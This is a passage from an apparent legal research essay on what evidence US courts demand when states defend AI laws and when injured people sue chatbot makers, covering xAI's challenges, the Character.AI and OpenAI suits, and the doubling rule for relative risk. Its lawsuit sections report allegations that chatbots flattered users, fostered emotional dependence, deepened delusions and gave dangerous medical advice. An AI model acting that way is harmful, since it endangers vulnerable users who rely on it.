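A state defending an AI law in court has to justify it with general facts, as Brandeis did, so these cases are the closest modern counterpart to Muller. The challenges in Lochner and Muller were based on freedom of contract, which the Supreme Court stopped enforcing strictly in 1937. AI companies instead mostly invoke the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. How much evidence a state needs depends largely on whether and how its law burdens speech.

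For an ordinary economic rule, the state needs almost no evidence of harm, so Oregon could win Muller today without Brandeis's 113-page brief. Judges ask only whether the law has a rational basis, and in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993) the Supreme Court wrote that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data."

Judges apply stricter tests to laws that burden speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for laws that make a company publish something. The most lenient is named after Zauderer, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. The table adds the rational basis test for comparison.

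| Level of review | Typical law | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | An economic rule that does not burden speech | Lawmakers could have had a rational reason |
| Zauderer review | A required statement of fact about a product | The statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A limit on advertising, or a rule that affects speech whatever its content | The law directly advances a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
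| Strict scrutiny | A law that singles out speech for its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

### The video-game studies

In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), social science evidence failed to save a law under strict scrutiny. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. Because the law singled out games for their violent content, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck it down by seven votes to two.

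California relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few other researchers. In some of their experiments, people played a violent or a nonviolent game and then took a test. One test asked them to fill in the missing letter in "explo_e", and children who had played a violent game wrote "explode" more often than "explore". In another, players could blast an opponent with noise, and the researchers treated a louder blast as a sign of aggression. Other studies compared children's gaming habits with their behavior.

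The effects were small. In a 2010 review, Anderson and colleagues pooled studies with some 130,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between violent games and aggressive behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in aggressive behavior between people. Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects were "about the same" as those of violence on television, and conceded that researchers had found them with Bugs Bunny cartoons.

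Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, said the studies showed at best a correlation with "minuscule real-world effects". He adopted the appeals court's view that nearly all the research was correlational, which means that children who are already aggressive may prefer violent games. That criticism is a little unfair to the experiments, because when researchers assign the games at random, prior aggression can't explain the difference between the groups. But the experiments had another weakness, because making a loud noise in a laboratory is very different from committing an assault. Scalia also asked why California had not restricted cartoons if they had the same effect.

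California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that lawmakers could choose between competing studies. Scalia answered that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice." His answer reverses the rule Brandeis took from Harlan's dissent, that courts should resolve doubt in favor of the law.

In his dissent, Justice Breyer listed well over a hundred articles on both sides, compiled with help from the Court's library. He said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to decide who was right. In an argument that seems close to Brandeis's own, he would have deferred to the legislature because professional bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics saw a significant risk.

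### Where legislatures get more deference

California's argument came from Turner Broadcasting v. FCC. In 1992 Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise fail. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the rule did not depend on what the stations broadcast. In 1994 the Court found too little evidence for the prediction and sent the case back. The parties spent eighteen months building a record of tens of thousands of pages, and in 1997 the Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that Congress needed only to have drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, whether or not that conclusion was right.

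This comes close to what Brandeis asked for, except that Congress needed real evidence and the cable companies had a chance to challenge it. A court applying Turner's level of review could uphold an AI law even if scientists still dispute the studies supporting it.

Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025) gave states more room to restrict minors' access to sexual material online. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the checks burden adults only incidentally.

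Texas did not have to prove that pornography injures children. In Ginsberg v. New York (1968), the Court had let New York ban sales of sexual magazines to minors, although it said it was "very doubtful" that the legislature's finding of harm was "an accepted scientific fact". Violent games got more protection in Brown because the Court has never treated violent speech as a category that states may keep from children, although it has done so for some sexual material.

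The Texas law had also required the sites to post warnings that pornography is addictive and harms the developing brain. A federal appeals court blocked those warnings in 2024, and they were not at issue in the Supreme Court. Texas could therefore regulate the sites based on its belief about the harm, but could not require companies to publish that belief.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

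California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. The company argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

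In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing its AI training disclosure law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Bernal thought the summaries required by the law were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny.

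He asked whether the summaries would be useful, not whether AI models had harmed anybody, and thought it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could learn anything from them. Like Peckham in Lochner, he relied on common sense, though this time it helped the state. He warned that further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning. California could probably defend this law better by testing whether people understand and use the summaries than by collecting examples of harm.

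Evidence of harm might even have hurt the state's case. xAI quoted a passage about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" to argue that California wanted to influence the output of xAI's models. Bernal rejected the argument because the passage came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and lawmakers had not adopted it in the statute or elsewhere. If lawmakers had made such a finding themselves, xAI would have had a better argument for strict scrutiny.

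On appeal, the law's supporters have said more about harm. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups cited documented cases of child sexual abuse images in training datasets, and risks to privacy and public health, in an amicus brief. The coalition also argued that xAI had already complied without apparent damage to its business. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, which argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems. The abuse images are probably the strongest evidence of harm in the case, but their presence in datasets does not show that a high-level summary would have revealed them.

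xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse Bernal on November 18, 2026. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

That court's recent record on compelled disclosure is mixed. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that in November 2026 the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Earlier, it blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children, because companies would have had to "opine on" harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold think courts may be more comfortable with laws that require plain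 facts than with laws that require judgments or make a company call its own product harmful. If so, a law that requires AI companies to publish risk assessments would be harder to defend than AB 2013.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

xAI also sued over a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. It lost its request for an injunction in September 2026. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, because of its interest in protecting people from the spread of sexualized images. The balance of equities is a comparison of what each side would suffer while the case goes on. Harm to the public counts at this step even if a court has not decided whether it justifies the law.

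The judge also held it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months to sue. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes that reasoning on the ground that losing free-speech rights does not become harmless with time. Mike Masnick, who writes for the same site, agrees that nudification apps are bad but considers the law far too broad. Better evidence about victims would not answer that objection, since a law can address a real injury and still ban too much lawful speech.

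### Laws to protect children online

States have defended more laws on children's use of social media than on chatbots, and the results vary widely.

- **Colorado.** A federal judge blocked required warnings to minors about the health effects of social media in November 2025. Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025) reports that the provision was likely to fail strict scrutiny.
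- **Arkansas.** The state banned features that platforms know can have harmful effects. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025), a judge blocked the law because it reached too much protected speech.
- **Virginia.** A judge blocked daily time limits for minors in February 2026. DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026) notes that states have a legitimate interest in protecting children, but the First Amendment limits how they can pursue it.
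- **Ohio.** The state won in a federal appeals court in June 2026. Masnick complains that the opinion opens with selected horror stories and leaves out the evidence on the other side. If that is fair, the judges treated harm to children much as Brewer treated harm to women, as something widely believed.

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Meta, TikTok and Google a preliminary injunction against California's Senate Bill 976, which forbids platforms to show minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. In the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila recited the legislature's findings that about 95 percent of teenagers use social media and more than a third say they use it constantly. He also mentioned a Surgeon General's report on poor sleep, depression and self-harm. But he did not test this evidence,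 because he decided that the companies had not shown their feeds to be expressive.

Davila's decision depended on how the feeds work. Meta's system estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into a score. Davila concluded that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. He cited an amicus brief by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a group of scholars, who argued that these systems evaluate users and select content without regard to its meaning. The brief's account of the engineering helped California more than the state's evidence about teenagers' health, although Davila noted that later evidence could change the result.

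States have particular trouble defending required warnings when the evidence behind them is still disputed. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific debate made the warnings "controversial," which took them outside Zauderer review. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the trade group NetChoice is now challenging New York's mental health warnings for social media, and California's warning law faces a similar suit. A warning that chatbots cause delusions would face the same objection until researchers largely agree that they do.

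### Is what a chatbot writes protected speech?

California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. In an analysis of the bill, the California Legislature cited adolescent suicides, mental health crises linked to chatbots, and users who reported intense emotional dependency. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, raised possible constitutional problems while it was still in committee, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

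Those incidents would easily meet a rational basis test but would probably fail strict scrutiny, because a series of tragedies is even weaker evidence of causation than the video-game experiments were. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether chatbot output is speech, which a federal judge declined to decide in May 2025 in a lawsuit over a boy's death.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes both sides on whether chatbot output should be protected as speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, fears that without protection, governments could restrict what people learn from chatbots based on viewpoint. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing technology companies, says chatbot output isn't meant to communicate any person's thoughts.

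Branum's worry is serious because, if chatbot answers had no protection, a state could forbid answers that criticize its governor and would need only a rational justification. Even if a chatbot has no thoughts to express, its users have a right to receive information. Davila rejected a similar argument about feeds because teenagers could still search for the same videos, but a person who asks a chatbot a question usually can't find the same answer elsewhere.

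Bergman's view fits Davila's reasoning better. No employee chooses the words of a particular chatbot reply, just as nobody at Meta chooses which cat video a user sees. But AI companies do write rules about what their chatbots should refuse to discuss. These rules resemble the content standards that Davila did consider expressive.

Design features are also in dispute. In *Brief of Profs. Jane Bambauer and Eugene Volokh in Support of Defendants-Appellants*, Bambauer and Volokh (2025) defend autoplay and endless scrolling on social media as choices about how to present speech, like a novelist's cliffhangers. They add that these features make it only slightly easier to keep browsing, so restricting them would do little good. A chatbot company could make the same arguments against a limit on flattery or late-night notifications. The state would then need to measure how much the feature adds to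 the harm, which it could not learn from the total number of troubled users.

Courts will probably judge these laws provision by provision. A ban on encouraging self-harm looks like a rule about content, and if the output is speech, the state may need the causal proof that California lacked in Brown. A limit on session length that applies whatever the topic is more likely to get intermediate scrutiny, where solid but disputed research could be enough. Virginia's time limits show, though, that a legitimate purpose won't always save such a rule. The reminder that a chatbot is not human should need the least evidence, because it states a fact about the product that no company is likely to dispute.

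## What must an injured person prove against an AI company?

Unlike a state defending a law, a person who sues for damages must prove every one of a set of points, called elements, to win a claim. State law sets the elements, so the details vary by state. For an injury involving a chatbot, the plaintiff usually claims that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective or the company failed to warn of its dangers, and that the defect or lack of warning caused the injury. Most plaintiffs also claim negligence, which depends on how carefully the company behaved.

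Nobody has yet proved all of this to a court. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed federal dockets and attorneys general's websites and reported that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of October 25, 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the question as open on December 1. So far there are only allegations and early rulings, mostly in suits against Character Technologies, which ran the companion app Character.AI, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

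### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule generally does not cover services or the ideas in a book.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Anne Conway had to decide how the law should classify a chatbot app. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had spent ten months in intimate, sometimes sexual conversations with chatbots imitating characters from Game of Thrones, that he grew withdrawn and quit his basketball team, and that he wrote to one of the chatbots moments before he died. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the suit. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides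 only whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no finding that the app had harmed anyone.

In May, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the suit go forward, including Garcia's claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at her.

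The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway noted that courts had refused to treat the contents of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books as products when families blamed them for deaths. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit claiming that it distracted a driver, because the plaintiff objected to how the app worked, not to any idea in it. Conway took the same approach and held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

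Under this distinction, the lack of an age check, and of any way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, is a feature of the product. The characters' messages about sex and suicide are not, although Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects made those conversations possible. The characters' human mannerisms are harder to classify. Conway counted them as design choices, but an "Uhm" written to make a character seem nervous is also text.

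Research on harm can't settle whether software is legally a product, but it can help if researchers organize it by feature. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts now ask whether particular features work like traditional product components or safety mechanisms, not whether software in general is a product. A study showing that persistent memory harms users whatever they talk about would keep a plaintiff's claim on the design side of Conway's distinction between design and content. A collection of disturbing chat excerpts might make the claim about content instead.

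The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to characters in video games without explaining what made the two alike. She also cited Justice Barrett's doubt, in a social media case, about whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to select what to remove.

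The judge in the Character.AI case left open whether chatbot output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis "cursory" and points out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". If a higher court decides that chatbot output is speech, claims about what a chatbot wrote will be at serious risk of failing, but claims about age checks may well survive.

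### Was the design defective?

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. Under the other test, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits. They consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what users would lose by it.

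Many states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a case about a construction loader, the state's highest court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This could matter a great deal, because most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California.

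In those suits, plaintiffs attack the features around the language model as much as the model itself. Lawyers for seven of them filed a November 2025 memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re* (2026). The lawyers blame human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, persistent attempts to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability that can displace other people. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine also ask in their suit whether monitoring signals should have changed ChatGPT's behavior, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

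A company can argue that training shaped the model in ways engineers cannot trace to a faulty part, so there is nothing to redesign. This argument is stronger for the model than for the features around it, because engineers can change a memory setting or an age check separately and test the result.

Systematic evidence could help more with this element than with any other except causation. The risk-benefit test depends partly on how likely the harm is, and a list of tragedies can't show that without the total number of users. According to the plaintiffs' own memorandum, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The company can also present users whom the chatbot helped, perhaps some in a crisis, so a study that counts only injuries leaves out the benefits side of the comparison.

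The best evidence of a safer design would probably come from running two versions of a chatbot on the same conversations. Since a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, researchers would have to repeat each conversation many times and compare how often each version encouraged a delusion or steered the user toward help. They would also need to check that the safer version was still useful for ordinary work. The plaintiff would have to show which version the injured person used and that the alternative would probably have changed what happened to them.

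Proving what consumers expect depends less on statistics. A survey might show that most parents expect a chatbot to stop romantic talk with a child, but jurors can also draw on their own experience with such products.

### Did the company warn users and take reasonable care?

A company that knows of a danger its users would not recognize generally has to warn them. Even under strict liability, California requires warnings only about risks that were known, or that scientists could have discovered, when the company distributed the product. The date of a study therefore matters. A study published after the injury may help prove that a chatbot can cause harm, but it does little to show what the company should have told people beforehand.

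The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Conway wrote that under Florida law a person who did not read the label, or who already knew the risk, can't win a failure-to-warn claim. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers, which only evidence about her and her household could prove.

To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it. The defendants in Garcia cited the usual rule that nobody has a duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway accepted that they had no custody of Sewell, but found that they owed a duty because, by releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

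Garcia relied on warnings from inside Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to the chatbot's text. Foreseeability is the part of a damages suit that comes closest to Muller v. Oregon. A careful company may have to act on a danger that researchers have not yet proved, so reports too weak to prove causation can still help show what the company should have foreseen.

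General warnings may not be enough when the danger comes from one user's plans. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no duty to warn. Figures on how many users discuss violence would not show what OpenAI should have understood from the gunman's messages.

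Some plaintiffs use criminal law to prove negligence. Four of the suits against OpenAI allege that the company broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It will be hard to prove that the company acted deliberately, because no employee wrote the chatbot's messages.

### Did the chatbot cause the injury?

Besides general causation, the plaintiff has to prove specific causation, that the chatbot caused this person's injury. Research can support general causation only if it is about the harm in question. The lawyers for the seven plaintiffs wrote in their memorandum that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." Some of the papers they cited there concern risks to mental health, but one of the others is a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients, and another is about chatbots' potential for emotional support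 in different cultures. The lawyers' request didn't depend on these two papers, because they were only asking the court to group the cases. An expert who relied on the papers at trial to show that chatbots cause psychosis would be open to challenge on cross-examination.

Specific causation can be difficult to prove even when the plaintiff has every message. Sewell's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was responsible. A defense lawyer would have used this to argue that Character.AI was not the cause, and Garcia's lawyers would have replied that the therapist did not know about Character.AI. To choose between these accounts, a jury would need to see when his symptoms began and how they changed as he used the app.

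Companies have three further defenses, and each mixes general and individual facts.

- **Suicide as an intervening act.** Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free decision that broke the chain of causation. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court allowed liability where a defendant's negligence left the person unable to resist the impulse, but not where the person could still control the act. It was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious distress. Deciding which description fits takes psychiatric evidence about the person who died.
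- **Misuse.** In its answer to the Raines' complaint, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse is a much weaker defense if the company could have foreseen it. Data showing that many teenagers use a chatbot in the same forbidden way would help a plaintiff here.
- **Prior illness.** OpenAI also said that Adam had been at risk of self-harm for years before he used ChatGPT. A defendant is generally liable for making an existing illness worse, even in an unusually fragile person, but not for harm that would have happened anyway. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which this will probably be the main dispute, because the plaintiff says he had bipolar disorder and that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions.

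Finally, the plaintiff has to prove damage, such as medical costs, lost earnings, suffering or a family's loss. Studies of how patients usually recover may help estimate future costs. The other evidence comes from bills, employment records and people who knew the injured person.

### How the Character.AI cases ended

Garcia never had to prove any of this because the case settled. According to Moen, the parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle. It became part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July. On October 15 the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring it again. The court docket does not show the terms. The settlement left the speech question unanswered, and no jury heard whatever evidence the families' lawyers had gathered about the app.

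Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days before that dismissal. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that also mentions "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." The lawsuits may have contributed, but they were not the only cause. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the bankruptcy court approved bidding rules for a sale on November 4.

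Anyone who wins damages from a bankrupt company may collect only a fraction of them, so another part of Conway's ruling matters more than it seemed to in 2025. She let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component maker because Garcia claimed that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate it. She also let a claim for aiding and abetting proceed, though Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew the app was defective.

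### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards, fostered emotional dependence in their son and contributed to his death by suicide. Seven more suits followed on November 6. Some concern deaths, and others were brought by people who say ChatGPT made them delusional.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve suits into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, under a California procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Murphy paused every case, including the Raines' suit, which was filed first, until a coordination judge took over.

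*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the proceeding has since grown to 33 suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four that private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on October 14, the same day eight states sued OpenAI. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed one of the four. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that these conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

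Other plaintiffs allege physical injury from medical advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's answers led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on ChatGPT's advice about her medication, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Research on chatbots and delusions would not help these plaintiffs, who would need studies of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and how often patients follow it.

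### One product, millions of different conversations

The lawyers who asked for coordination stressed that all eight cases in their petition, including Raine, involved the same model, GPT-4o, and injuries in or after April 2025. They expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts, and saw no reason to repeat this for each case. They relied on a 1992 decision in which an appeals court allowed coordination of some 600 breast implant cases, even though the manufacturers, designs and injuries differed.

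In coordinated cases, the plaintiffs share discovery and get one set of rulings on the legal questions, but each still has to prove his or her own injury. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds them all. Courts normally allow a class action for damages only if the questions that members share outweigh those that differ. The women who sued Wal-Mart failed to show that they shared even one such question.

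AI products can make it both easier and harder to treat injured users as a group. When one model replaces thousands of separate human decisions, a single design choice can injure people everywhere in the same way, and the evidence about that choice is the same for all of them. But ChatGPT writes different text for every user. The memory and emotional mirroring that plaintiffs call defects make each conversation different, so stronger proof that the product adapts to its user makes it harder to group the users together.

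Claims that do not depend on what the chatbot wrote are easier to combine. The day before the Habib suit, a mother and her two children proposed a class action accusing OpenAI of improperly collecting children's data. If the company collected every child's data in the same way, a court can decide whether that was lawful without reading the conversations.

Under present law, research might convincingly show that a chatbot's design had harmed one user in ten thousand, and every one of those users could still lose because they couldn't prove the design had harmed them in particular. Legislatures could make injury claims easier to group by penalizing a company for releasing a chatbot without a required safeguard, even if the plaintiff can't prove what the safeguard would have prevented, though companies would then sometimes pay for violations that hurt nobody.

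## How does research on many people become proof about one?

People who sued over asbestos, cigarettes and prescription drugs had this problem long before anyone sued over a chatbot. Their lawyers could cite studies of thousands of people to show that a product can harm people (general causation), but they also had to prove that it had harmed a particular person (specific causation).

Epidemiologists study how often illnesses occur in different groups and why. They mostly work on general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, explains that epidemiologists call an exposure a cause if the exposed group would have had fewer cases of the disease without it. This doesn't identify which people in the group would have stayed well. A court has to decide whether one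 particular person would have escaped harm without the product, and nobody can observe the same person over the same months both with and without it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives a rare example in which the cause of one person's harm can be identified, a bullet in a body that investigators can match to a gun.

A few chatbot injuries can be traced to their cause much as a bullet wound can. If a chatbot recommends a dose of medicine and a patient takes exactly that dose and is poisoned, the chat log and a blood test provide most of the proof. Delusions and depression have many possible causes and leave no similar physical evidence of their cause, so plaintiffs who blame a chatbot for them are likely to need statistics.

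### Relative risk and the doubling rule

Relative risk (RR) is the rate of a harm among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people not exposed. In an invented example, 6 in every 1,000 users of a chatbot have a psychiatric crisis within a year, compared with 4 in every 1,000 non-users. The relative risk is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5.

If the two groups are otherwise alike, 4 of the 6 crises would have happened anyway and 2 are extra. The extra share of cases among the exposed is (RR − 1)/RR, which here is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If a jury knows only that a woman used the chatbot and had a crisis, one third looks like the probability that the chatbot caused it. That is too low for a preponderance of the evidence, so no user could win on these statistics alone. Yet if the chatbot had 10 million users, 20,000 of their 60,000 crises that year would be extra.

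When the relative risk passes 2, the exposure accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people, so some courts treat a doubled risk as the point where causation becomes more likely than not. Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who defends companies in such suits, lists rulings on both sides in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, on his blog Tortini. In one breast-implant case, a court thought a relative risk of 1.24 was "not worth serious consideration for proving causation". In Landrigan v. Celotex (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's highest court declined to make 2 a fixed threshold.

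A strict threshold can also be too generous to plaintiffs. If 9 in 1,000 users had a crisis, the relative risk would be 2.25 and the share 56 percent. Each of the 90,000 users who had a crisis could then claim that the chatbot probably caused it, although 40,000 of them would have had one anyway.

Regulators don't have to sort users this way. Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Schachtman's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even when the probability that it causes harm is very low, while a court needs a probability above 50 percent. An agency or a legislature could reasonably act on 20,000 extra crises even if no individual victim could win a lawsuit.

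### Why the share is not the probability of causation

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the doubling rule rests on a mistake. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), Greenland writes that experts commonly equate the attributable share with the probability of causation, and that this error has entered precedents and legislation. The share counts only extra cases, but a product can also contribute to cases that would have happened anyway, for instance by bringing them on sooner.

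*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with four people. A and B are exposed to a hazard, and each has an unexposed twin. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later in the study. B and B's twin both survive. By the end, one of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable share is zero, even though the hazard shortened A's life.

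The invented chatbot could work the same way. Suppose it brought forward by a few months the four crises that would have happened anyway. It would then have contributed to all six crises, but the yearly totals would be the same. A plaintiff could use this to argue causation, though someone who lost only a few months of health might recover much less money.

The totals also don't show any crises that the chatbot prevented. If it prevented two crises per 1,000 users and caused four others, the total would still be six, but the chatbot would have caused four of the six. With figures like these, a company that proves its chatbot prevented some crises may strengthen the case that the chatbot caused those that occurred.

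In *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, the philosopher Alex Broadbent thinks a sound relative risk sets a minimum for the probability of causation. A figure above 2 can therefore prove a case when there is no other evidence, but a lower figure doesn't disprove one. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean tobacco case, adds that this minimum holds only if nothing about the plaintiff makes causation more or less likely than usual. A court must weigh the figure with everything else it knows about the person.

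Schachtman replies on Tortini that these objections are "potentially true, but the burden remains on the proponent". He is right that a plaintiff can't win just by pointing out that the chatbot might have hastened a crisis. That is a reason to ask for more evidence, but some courts have gone further and treated a relative risk below 2 as if it were conclusive.

He also says that researchers who suspect that risk varies can study the relevant subgroup. This point may help plaintiffs more than he intends. Suppose that in the invented example, one in five users and one in five non-users have a history of serious mental illness.

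| Group | Crises per 1,000 non-users | Crises per 1,000 users | Relative risk | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history of illness | 1 | 3 | 3 | Two thirds |
| History of illness | 16 | 18 | 1.125 | One ninth |
| Everyone | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | One third |

A user with no history could now meet the civil standard, while a user with a history would need other evidence, even though the chatbot adds two crises per 1,000 in both groups. The doubling rule therefore works against the people most likely to have a crisis, because so many of them would have had one without the chatbot. Subgroups also contain fewer cases, so their figures are less certain, and a lawyer who checks enough subgroups will probably find a favorable result by chance.

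### From an association to a cause

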